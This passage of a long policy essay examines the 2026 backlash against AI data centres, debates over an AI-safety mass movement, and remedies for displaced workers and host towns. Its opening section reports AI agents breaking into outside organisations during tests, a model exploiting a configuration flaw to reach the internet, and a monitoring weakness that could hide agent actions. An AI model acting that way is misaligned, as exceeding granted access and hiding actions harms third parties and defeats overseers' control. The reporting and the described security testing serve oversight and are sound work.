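The models kept improving too. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 a year since September 2024. METR's measure of task length is less useful here because the strongest models have reached the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The revolt against data centres could not yet have affected either measure, because companies trained the models of 2026 in buildings they had planned long before it. Any effect would appear in 2027 or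 later.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

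The pauses came before the November elections, so the votes can't have caused them. Fear of a hostile public may still have contributed, because a company that expects investigations has more reason to stop after an accident. But the companies had an obvious reason to pause anyway, because their own agents were attacking other organisations. OpenAI has since told more than 100 of these organisations about unauthorised activity.

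OpenAI used the September pause to improve security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected safeguards for its products in use, but they hadn't verified this. A six-month data centre delay caused by a planning dispute doesn't give anyone a reason to do this kind of work.

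### Where would blocked work go?

A backlash would push some AI development abroad. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres had become better organised, and that it was expanding its network in other countries to depend less on the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in investor filings, so the warning alone is weak evidence. The decision to build elsewhere is better evidence, though it could also be explained by the need to serve foreign customers.

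Moving a project also takes time and money, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes, so opponents can redirect AI and slow it at the same time. Anthropic has agreements worth tens of billions of dollars for sites in Texas, where the incoming governor has promised a moratorium. If it had to replace one of these sites with one in another country, it would probably lose months, and American state law would not apply to the new building.

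A shortage of compute might also change who gets to use AI. A developer with too few chips has to choose between serving the public, serving its richest clients and doing its own research. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, considers where this could lead in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He thinks that if the transition to AGI goes badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" of problems that make one another worse. He compares this with the start of the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict.

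In one of his scenarios, people blame AI for heavy job losses, data centre construction slows, and developers reserve scarce compute for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and stops the public from using new models. The best systems now work only on AI research and national security. China stops sharing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

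Barak offers this as a rough outline, and this exact sequence is very unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong. It is more useful for showing where public opposition matters. The backlash causes the compute shortage, but the move into secrecy happens because a government panics after an attack, which could also happen in a country where AI was popular. Parts of the scenario have already occurred without any secrecy. Barak imagines the public learning about hidden models because they act in the outside world without permission, and OpenAI's agents acted that way in July.

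Barak has another worry that fits existing politics better. A government could swing between promoting AI for growth or defence and restricting it to satisfy voters. At worst, it would block self-driving cars and medical AI, which people can see, while rushing to deploy autonomous weapons, which they mostly can't. Barak works at OpenAI, whose business is making its models widely available, so he has an interest in arguing that the best models should stay that way. But the concern doesn't depend on where he works, because voters can reject a data centre at a public meeting but have no similar chance to reject a classified weapons programme.

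A backlash might also help the developers that say least about danger. Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). It also expects its public profile to draw extra attention to data centres linked to it. If Anthropic is right, a rival that never mentions catastrophe would face less backlash. This would be bad for safety only if the outspoken company is more careful than its rival, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* criticises Anthropic for playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

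### When does a delay reduce the risk?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the same delay can help or do harm. Developer A needs 24 months to build AGI and developer B needs 36. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if A finishes first and 20% if B does, because B is less careful. A uses any delay for safety work, and every six months of it removes 2 percentage points of risk. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the delays in months, the chance of catastrophe in per cent is

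$$P = \begin{cases} 10 - \dfrac{d_A}{3} & \text{if } 24 + d_A < 36 + d_B \\[6pt] 20 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Delay to A | Delay to B | A finishes | B finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Month 24 | Month 36 | 10% |
| 6 months | None | Month 30 | Month 36 | 8% |
| 18 months | None | Month 42 | Month 36 | 20% |
| 18 months | 18 months | Month 42 | Month 54 | 4% |

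Delaying A alone lowers the risk only until A loses its lead. An 11-month delay lowers the risk to 6.3%, but a 13-month delay raises it to 20%. Nobody knows the size of the lead that precisely. If a six-month delay to A creates a chance $p$ that B wins, the risk in percent is $8(1-p) + 20p$, which is below the original 10% only if $p$ is less than one in six. Even a short delay can therefore raise the risk if the race is close.

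The result also depends on A using the delay for safety work. If A just waits for a building permit, delaying both developers leaves the risk at 10%, and delaying A alone can only do harm. OpenAI's September pause fits this assumption fairly well, although it lasted less than two weeks. A local moratorium fits it badly, and a shortage of data centres might even reduce safety research, which also needs chips.

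The third row looks so bad because B is twice as dangerous as A. If B were as careful as A, an 18-month delay to A would leave the risk at 10%, where it started. Americans who oppose slowing down usually picture B as a Chinese developer, but both the difference in risk and B's fixed schedule are assumptions. If B mainly copies A's methods and stays 12 months behind, slowing A also slows B, and the risk falls to 4% without any agreement between them.

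An American backlash would resemble the last row of the table if the close competitors were all American, since local bans apply to every company, and the second or third row if the main rival were Chinese. Barak notes that the Chinese public is much more positive about AI and that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But moratoria have so far delayed only a small share of American construction, so the second row is a better guide than the third, assuming the American lead is close to a year.

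The model also helps explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition makes sense if a careful developer that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which doesn't have to slow down until its competitors agree to.

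Barak thinks a pause might not produce an orderly delay even if it covered everyone. Companies that couldn't train new models might compete harder to sell the ones they had, and countries might race to do research just below the agreement's limit. He finds the case for a pause most convincing when the aim is to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, because governments that reacted quickly to Covid-19 have been slow on climate change.

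### Would support for restraint last?

In the model, governments can slow AI whenever they choose. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may lose this ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train.

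This plan could lose public support. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become easier to see, and people may want better medicine or more capable companions from the next models. Barnett thinks this dependence would be hard to reverse. He also expects AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against restraint, but thinks their influence could be reversed. He accepts that job losses or criminal misuse might turn people against AI despite its benefits.

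So far, wider use of AI hasn't made Americans less worried. But people can say they are worried without giving anything up. A better test would be whether a hospital that had replaced its schedulers with AI would support a rule that made the software worse. Barnett's plan is designed partly to avoid that choice by letting people keep using existing models and give up only future ones. That should make it easier to defend than a ban on AI products.

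Delay also has a cost that supporters of moratoria rarely mention. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and the estimates Barnett cites for the annual reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a certain model needs 100,000 chips to train today. After an 18-month halt to construction, it would need about

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^{1.5}} \approx 19{,}000$$

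chips at the slow rate, and about 215 at the fast one. A halt to building with no limit on research would therefore do less each month to stop anyone from training that model.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, so governments can keep track of it. The enormous American data centres that local campaigners most want to stop are also the easiest for inspectors to monitor. If opposition led companies to spread their chips across many smaller sites and more countries, it would be harder for a later government to restrain AI.

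## Should AI safety advocates build a mass movement?

People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether to turn public hostility into a mass movement. Most of them have worked as insiders, doing research, briefing officials or taking jobs at AI companies. Some now want to organise marches, local chapters and a voting bloc. Others fear that a movement would soon demand things that do little for safety, and that it would make the insiders lose their credibility. These sceptics have been right about some of the risks. But AI would have entered mass politics even if safety advocates had avoided it, because politicians and residents' groups took up the issue without them.

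### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht set out the sceptics' case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. His first point is that few people will march because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or inequality. These recruits would have demands that are easier to explain, and Leicht expects them to end up setting the movement's direction.

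He also thinks a movement can't keep its demands up to date. Members commit to a few specific goals and tend to treat any change as betrayal, while the policies that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. For example, he says a campaign to limit training runs above $10^{25}$ operations would already have been unworkable by 2025. Some movements can change course because they have a visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but a movement to reduce the risk of extinction has no such measure.

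His most original argument is about sponsorship. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters doesn't much care about 5,000 votes, but may take them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. The sign is worth less if a wealthy donor could have produced the crowd anyway. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that the public mood is strong. A large protest has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. After seeing one, she should put the chance of a strong mood at

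$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 72\%.$$

If paid organisers raise those chances to 80% and 50%, the same protest should move her estimate only to 41%. Leicht thinks the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws partly because the opposition looked genuine. He worries that once donors start building a movement, politicians will dismiss even the support that would have existed without the donors.

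This argument applies better to crowds and phone calls than to polls or elections. A donor can hire organisers but would find it much harder to produce votes, and voters went against data centres in 44 of the 45 local measures with complete counts.

Finally, Leicht expects the public to blame all safety advocates for the worst behaviour of a few. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but doubts that the public could do so when both groups depend on the same donors. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has already had this problem. It hired John Sherman to run public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

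Leicht does not object to people organising themselves. In a comment headed *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, he calls democratic engagement "clearly important" but says he opposes building it strategically. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

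### What campaigners have built

The movement is still small. The table lists its main campaigns, including a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025.

| Campaign | Main demand | Size | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI, founded 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models until it is safe | About 300 marchers in London in February 2026, and hundreds in November | No law |
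| Stop the AI Race | Each lab's chief executive promises to pause if all the others do | About 400 marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 | No formal promise |
| Humans First | Government approval of the strongest models before release | More than 60 Trump allies signed its letter | No binding rule |
| ControlAI | Binding British rules, and a ban on superintelligence | 125 British lawmakers | Two debates, an amendment and a bill |
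| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 signatures | Bills with similar aims |

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The list shows that the worry crosses party lines, but signing required little of them.

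Marches have grown unevenly. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that Stop the AI Race attracted nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March and about 400 in July, some of whom worked in AI. Only about two dozen came to a rally under the same slogan in September, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Anthropic now says it would slow down if the whole industry did, which is close to what the marchers want, but accidents with its own models probably influenced that position more than the marches did.

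### Humans First as a test of Leicht's argument

Humans First has had almost exactly the trouble that Leicht predicted. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the center gave it a start-up loan. It launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. A month later it became a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser now at the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

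Opponents quickly called Humans First astroturf, a sponsored campaign posing as a grassroots one. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that "AI doomsayers" built the group to infiltrate the right. Kremer replies that she isn't for sale and that Humans First has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire whose foundation had funded the Center for AI Safety. She hasn't said how large the loan is, and Humans First had not repaid it by the summer. Transformer found the accusation mostly on X and in private Washington conversations, but thought it had contributed significantly to the change to a conservative identity.

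Humans First is still useful to its founders despite the attacks. In May, Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The next month, Trump ordered a voluntary version of this process. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the order, but an organisation that everyone had dismissed probably couldn't have gathered those signatures.

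Humans First was less successful at drawing crowds. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account, cites a Fox News finding that few people came to five of the group's July protests. More than 30 came to one in New Jersey despite wildfire smoke and a flood. The protesters were genuine, but most of those who spoke to Transformer had come to stop a local data centre rather than to campaign for AI safety, and knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

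### Will the anger find other leaders?

In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the public was already angry and that somebody would lead it. It said safety advocates had left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals by working behind closed doors. Alexander McCoy, who then led the left-wing half of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that whichever groups had organised would shape the law. Leicht fears that a coalition would push extinction off the agenda. Transformer answers that extinction is already last on the public's list of worries, so advocates have little to lose by joining a coalition.

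The publication has an interest here, since its main funder, Moskovitz's foundation, also gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million. But events have supported its prediction about leadership, since politicians didn't need safety researchers' permission to bring up data centres in the advertisements they paid for. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), citing a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in the latest campaign.

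*Artificial Debates* goes further and predicts that a professional political force will demand a ban on AI, whatever advocates do. It argues that a radical message is easier to communicate than a moderate one, and that social media has weakened the elite disapproval that used to hold radicals back. Many voters are already worried, and nobody has given them a positive reason for building AI. The paper points out that the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years, even though many people liked to drink.

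The prediction has come partly true. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause work on systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations until a federal review process exists. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a permanent ban. But these politicians want to prohibit a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, while *Artificial Debates* expected a campaign against AI in general. They also didn't act independently of the advocates, since two of the best-known, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had met Sanders in February.

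The bill is awkward for both sides. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* discussed the data-centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March and called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Six months later Sanders was trying to ban superintelligence, so his other causes had not displaced safety. But his bill relies on the threshold that Leicht had used as his example of an outdated demand.

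### ControlAI's briefings

Gabriel Alfour, drawing on his work with the campaign group ControlAI, offers a different reply in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). He argues that most politicians have never heard of the danger, so advocates should tell them about it plainly and stop worrying about sounding extreme. Experts had warned ControlAI that lawmakers would not discuss extinction. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed a statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding rules. Alfour concludes that persuasion is the easiest step, and that getting politicians' attention is much harder.

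A critic replying to Alfour on the forum LessWrong counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. He looked up five signatories and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. He also noted that 33 members had signed a motion about chatbots the same month, so gathering 35 names for a statement critical of AI may not be very hard.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters after sixteen months, or about eight a month, with roughly three staff working on it. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, had gained fewer than four a month. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge, and it doesn't show that signatures lead to laws. The campaign in the comparison that most clearly produced a law was Friends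 of the Earth's Big Ask, which got about 200,000 people to write to their representatives before the Climate Change Act of 2008. That supports building a movement more than it supports private briefings.

The number of supporters grew by 13 between February and May, more slowly than before, although Alfour had expected support to snowball. But ControlAI was also moving on to legislation. Eleven MPs had sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

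### Should advocates campaign on jobs and children?

Transformer and Alfour both disagree with Leicht but propose different strategies. Transformer argues that advocates should join campaigns about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, then explain that the same companies are creating the larger danger. Sherman calls these subjects "side roads". Alfour thinks advocates have spent a decade on side roads and should talk about extinction from the start.

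They may be thinking of different audiences. When researchers tested messages on the public, jobs and children moved people most and extinction least, but a lawmaker in a half-hour meeting has more time to follow an argument about extinction. Voters may also connect these issues themselves. A congressional candidate in rural Virginia writes in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* that people asked him about their children, their jobs and "rogue bots" at the same events.

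Joining other campaigns raises a problem of honesty. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, and another LessWrong commenter accused it of exaggerating the harm to slow AI down, which Alfour denied. A union that learned its ally cared mainly about extinction might feel used. Advocates can avoid this by saying openly what they fear most and supporting only demands they believe in. Leicht's narrow groups would work on many of the same subjects, so his disagreement with Transformer is partly about who should run such campaigns and whether to call them a safety movement.

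### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent is the American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, which also began with an expert. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The public could understand the proposal, though specialists argued about whether anyone could verify a freeze. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures.

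President Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze movement. The FBI later reported that the Soviet Union had tried to influence it but did not control it. Reagan's accusation came a month before those votes, so it evidently didn't destroy public support. This is some evidence against Leicht's fear about sponsorship, although the freeze had far more volunteers than any AI campaign has.

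The freeze movement had less success with its demand. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, and three weeks later voted to fund tests of a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the resolution. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer describes how politicians adopted the movement's language while weakening its demands. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze.

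The superpowers never agreed to the nuclear freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change in Reagan's policy. Others credit the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the treaty seems unlikely without him. At best, the movement made the US government more willing to negotiate but didn't determine what it sought from the negotiations. This should discourage safety advocates who need one precise rule, but it gives more hope to those who mainly want the United States to talk to China.

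### How climate change became partisan

Some movement builders share the sceptics' fear of partisanship. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants to avoid "at all costs" the kind of partisan divide that grew over climate change, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In Gallup polls analysed by Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011), the share of Democrats who said that the effects of global warming had already begun rose from about 60% in 2001 to about 70% in 2010, while the share of Republicans fell from about 49% to about 29%. The gap between the parties grew from 11 points to 41.

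The biggest climate marches came after 2010, so they can't have caused that split. McCright and Dunlap emphasise politicians and conservative organisations that spread doubt about the science. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that Republican voters were also reacting against Democratic politicians, whose climate messages appeared often in the news. If they are right, a movement matters less than which politicians the public associates with an issue.

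That should worry advocates who are pleased with the Sanders bill. The politicians calling loudest for a ban are on the left, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that the newly elected officials who favour a pause are too. Bannon and Kremer may therefore be more valuable than their small crowds suggest, because they make it harder for Republicans to dismiss AI safety as a Democratic cause.

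### What would show each side wrong?

Leicht would be wrong about sponsorship if Congress passed binding tests for frontier models with the help of a group like Humans First, whose funding was public knowledge. He would be wrong about drift if safety advocates' allies refused to trade those tests away for cheaper electricity or stronger rules on children's chatbots. Transformer's strategy would have failed if the new Congress passed the popular measures and dropped the tests without complaint from the coalition. Alfour's strategy would fail if the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement voted against a serious bill, or if no such bill came to a vote.

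The fear that a mass movement would make AI safety a partisan issue, like climate change, is the easiest to check. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails on AI. If the gap is still small after the 2028 presidential election, the comparison with climate change will have been too pessimistic.

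## What could reduce the grievances behind a backlash?

Governments could remove some of the grievances that campaigners hope to organise around. People worry about losing income, putting up with a nearby data centre, or having no say in these changes, and a remedy for one complaint may do little for the others. The remedies for lost income are the best tested, because the United States spent sixty years trying to help workers who had lost their jobs to imports.

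### Retraining, wage insurance and cash

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs. It paid laid-off workers more than ordinary unemployment insurance did and offered them free training, but it did not reach most of the people who needed it. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years. Chinese competition eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

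The workers that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did reach seem to have gained from it, although earlier studies suggested otherwise. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that TAA cost society a net $53,802 per participant. But its study followed workers for only four years, during a deep recession, and people who entered the programme may have differed from those who didn't.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided that problem by comparing similar workers whose applications the Labor Department had assigned to different investigators. Some investigators were much more lenient than others, so these workers had different chances of approval. Using data on about 300,000 workers, he estimated that approval raised earnings by roughly $50,000 over ten years, even though trainees gave up about $10,000 while they studied. In states with short courses, but not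 elsewhere, the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. He suspects that the new skills went out of date, which could happen faster with AI.

TAA also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. If someone who had earned $50,000 took a new job at $42,000, the government paid half the $8,000 gap for up to two years. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) summarises a study comparing workers just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years. Because they found work sooner, the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax, which together covered the cost of the insurance.

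Retraining and wage insurance help only if workers can find other jobs. Cash transfers don't depend on that, but they may not change anyone's politics. In an experiment that Sam Altman helped to fund, researchers gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues found little effect on the recipients' political views or participation. But people who had just lost their careers to automation might react differently.

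### Did the help change votes?

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) found that job losses from foreign competition lost President George W. Bush votes in 2004, but fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Leibenluft cites a similar study by Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, which found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher TAA approval rates. Places with more approvals may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions, so TAA may not explain all of the difference.

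These results can be reconciled with Gingrich's finding that welfare spending did little to weaken the link between automation and populist voting. A vote against Bush in 2004 was usually a vote for John Kerry, who was not a populist. TAA also helped people who had lost their jobs, while many of the workers drawn to populists were still employed and feared for their status, which an unemployment benefit can't restore.

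Unemployment benefits may reduce support for populists among people who lose their jobs. In *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, Foster and Frieden studied 189 western European elections between 1990 and 2017. Populists did worse where governments spent more on unemployment support, and better after cuts, especially among people who had been out of work. They estimate that with 25% more spending on labour-market programmes, an average voter's chance of supporting a populist party would be 7% instead of 13%. They don't claim the spending caused the difference, since countries that spend more also differ from others in many other ways.

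### Proposals from 2026

The policy institutes that want AI to advance quickly have proposed broad versions of this help. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire proposes programmes to move workers into new jobs, income support for those who lose out, and taxes that capture part of AI's gains. He would also let the government test advanced models before release and limit its use of AI to watch citizens. The Tony Blair Institute wants a labour-transition programme too, as well as a clean-energy strategy, a system of independent checks on AI, and a few quick, visible improvements to public services. Faster hospital appointments may improve patients' opinion of AI, but patients will still worry about their jobs. Neither proposal specifies who would qualify for help or how much they would get, and TAA failed on those details.

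Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk that governments could subsidise firms to hire junior office workers. Firms hire juniors partly to train them, but each firm is tempted to use AI agents instead and later hire people its competitors have trained. If they all do this, nobody will have experienced staff in a few years. The subsidy would help the young people whom wage insurance doesn't cover, but much of the money would go to firms for hires they would have made anyway. If a firm would have hired 90 juniors and a subsidy of $10,000 per hire leads it to hire 100, the government spends $1 million on ten extra jobs, or $100,000 each. Leicht accepts that the subsidy might be "a bridge to nowhere" if AI later takes the senior jobs too.

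He would raise the money through corporate income tax, which applies wherever the profits from AI end up. He opposes a tax on AI use because it would also fall on a firm that kept all its staff and gave them AI tools.

### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would take half the equity of the leading AI firms, with voting shares and seats on their boards, according to the Hoover Institution. Sam Altman has discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, citing the Financial Times.

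Altman's 5% comes to about $125 per person when divided among 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would give each person $5 a year, or about $50 if it held half of OpenAI. Neither amount could replace a wage today. The shares would be worth far more if AI took over most work, which is when people would most need the income.

Leicht calls government stakes "a horrible idea" because if public revenue depended on a few developers, officials would have a reason to help them keep AI profits at the expense of competitors and customers. He thinks a fund that bought shares across the whole economy instead would amount to a clumsy version of corporate income tax. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) adds that Norway's public fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener.

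Tech Policy Press suggests a separate fund with limited voting rights and no say over what models produce. This would make it harder for politicians to control the companies, but politicians would still gain from high AI profits. Corporate tax also gives them a reason to want high AI profits, but a weaker one, because the revenue comes from every industry.

### Making data centres pay for the grid

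Electricity tariffs, the prices and conditions that regulators approve, can keep some of a data centre's costs off other customers' bills. If a utility builds lines for a 100 MW data centre that ends up using 50 MW, other customers may have to pay for the unused half. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ordered new data centres above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, for up to 12 years. Under this rule, the 100 MW data centre would have to pay for 85 MW even if it used 50 MW.

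After the order, connection requests in AEP Ohio's area fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative. Removing them makes demand forecasts more accurate, but a tariff for wires doesn't stop real demand from raising the price of power plants across the region. To prevent that, data centres would need to bring new generation or use less power at peak times.

### Can companies pay towns to accept a data centre?

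Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested to Leicht that a company could offer every household in a town $20,000 a year for ten years. In a town of 400 households, roughly the size of Harwood, North Dakota, that would cost $80 million, or less than 3% of the $3 billion data centre there. Leicht thinks payments can overcome opposition in the town itself but not in state or national politics. He also warns that residents may recoil from an outside company that offers huge sums.

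A Swiss study supports his warning. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste store, whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the researchers added an offer of money. Many residents had apparently seen hosting the waste as a civic duty, and the money looked like a bribe. Few people feel a duty to host a data centre, so the effect may be weaker there.

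### Asking for consent first

Finland and Sweden found sites for nuclear waste by giving towns the power to refuse it. Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto. After years of studies at several sites, the council in Eurajoki voted 20–7 in January 2000 to accept the waste. Parliament approved the decision the next year by 159 votes to 3.

Test drilling by Sweden's nuclear waste company set off local protests, and in 1992 the company asked for volunteers instead. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed studies but then voted no in referendums, and the company left. Oskarshamn and Östhammar stayed in the process, with money from the national waste fund to pay for their own advice. In 2009, before the company chose between them, they agreed with its owners on investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, with about three-quarters going to the municipality that was not chosen.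 This made the money look less like a bribe. Östhammar was chosen, and it approved the site by 38 votes to 7 in 2020. In the United States, by contrast, Congress picked Yucca Mountain in 1987 and overrode Nevada's objection in 2002, and the country still has no permanent store for waste from its power reactors.

A developer could copy much of this by publishing its terms, paying for independent advice and letting the town withdraw until construction starts. But Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear reactors, so residents knew the industry and many depended on it. The process also took far longer than an AI company would wait. And the town's consent doesn't cover people elsewhere on the grid, who may pay higher bills without having had a vote.

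### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually picked by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Organisers might write to 10,000 households and get 300 volunteers, then draw 60 of them at random so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. People interested in the subject are still more likely to volunteer, so organisers sometimes also match the group to the range of opinion in polls.

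Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online information had the clearest effect on law. The government sent 200,000 text messages and selected 447 volunteers, who met online in small groups to discuss problems such as AI-generated scam advertisements. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements. The government already wanted to act on scams, so the assembly probably influenced the law's contents more than the decision to pass one.

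British citizens' panels on AI have had mixed results. In 2019 two citizens' juries of 18 people each considered when AI decisions should have to come with an explanation. They put accuracy first in medicine but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice, and the data protection regulator used their findings in its guidance. In 2023 an 11-member People's Panel on AI asked for a global body to govern AI and a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions, but the government set up neither.

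A government that ignores a citizens' assembly may add to the grievance. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. The members rated his government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Even a successful assembly gives only a few hundred people a say. Ireland addressed this by following its assembly on abortion with a referendum in 2018, open to all voters.

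### Do benefits from above settle a conflict over power?

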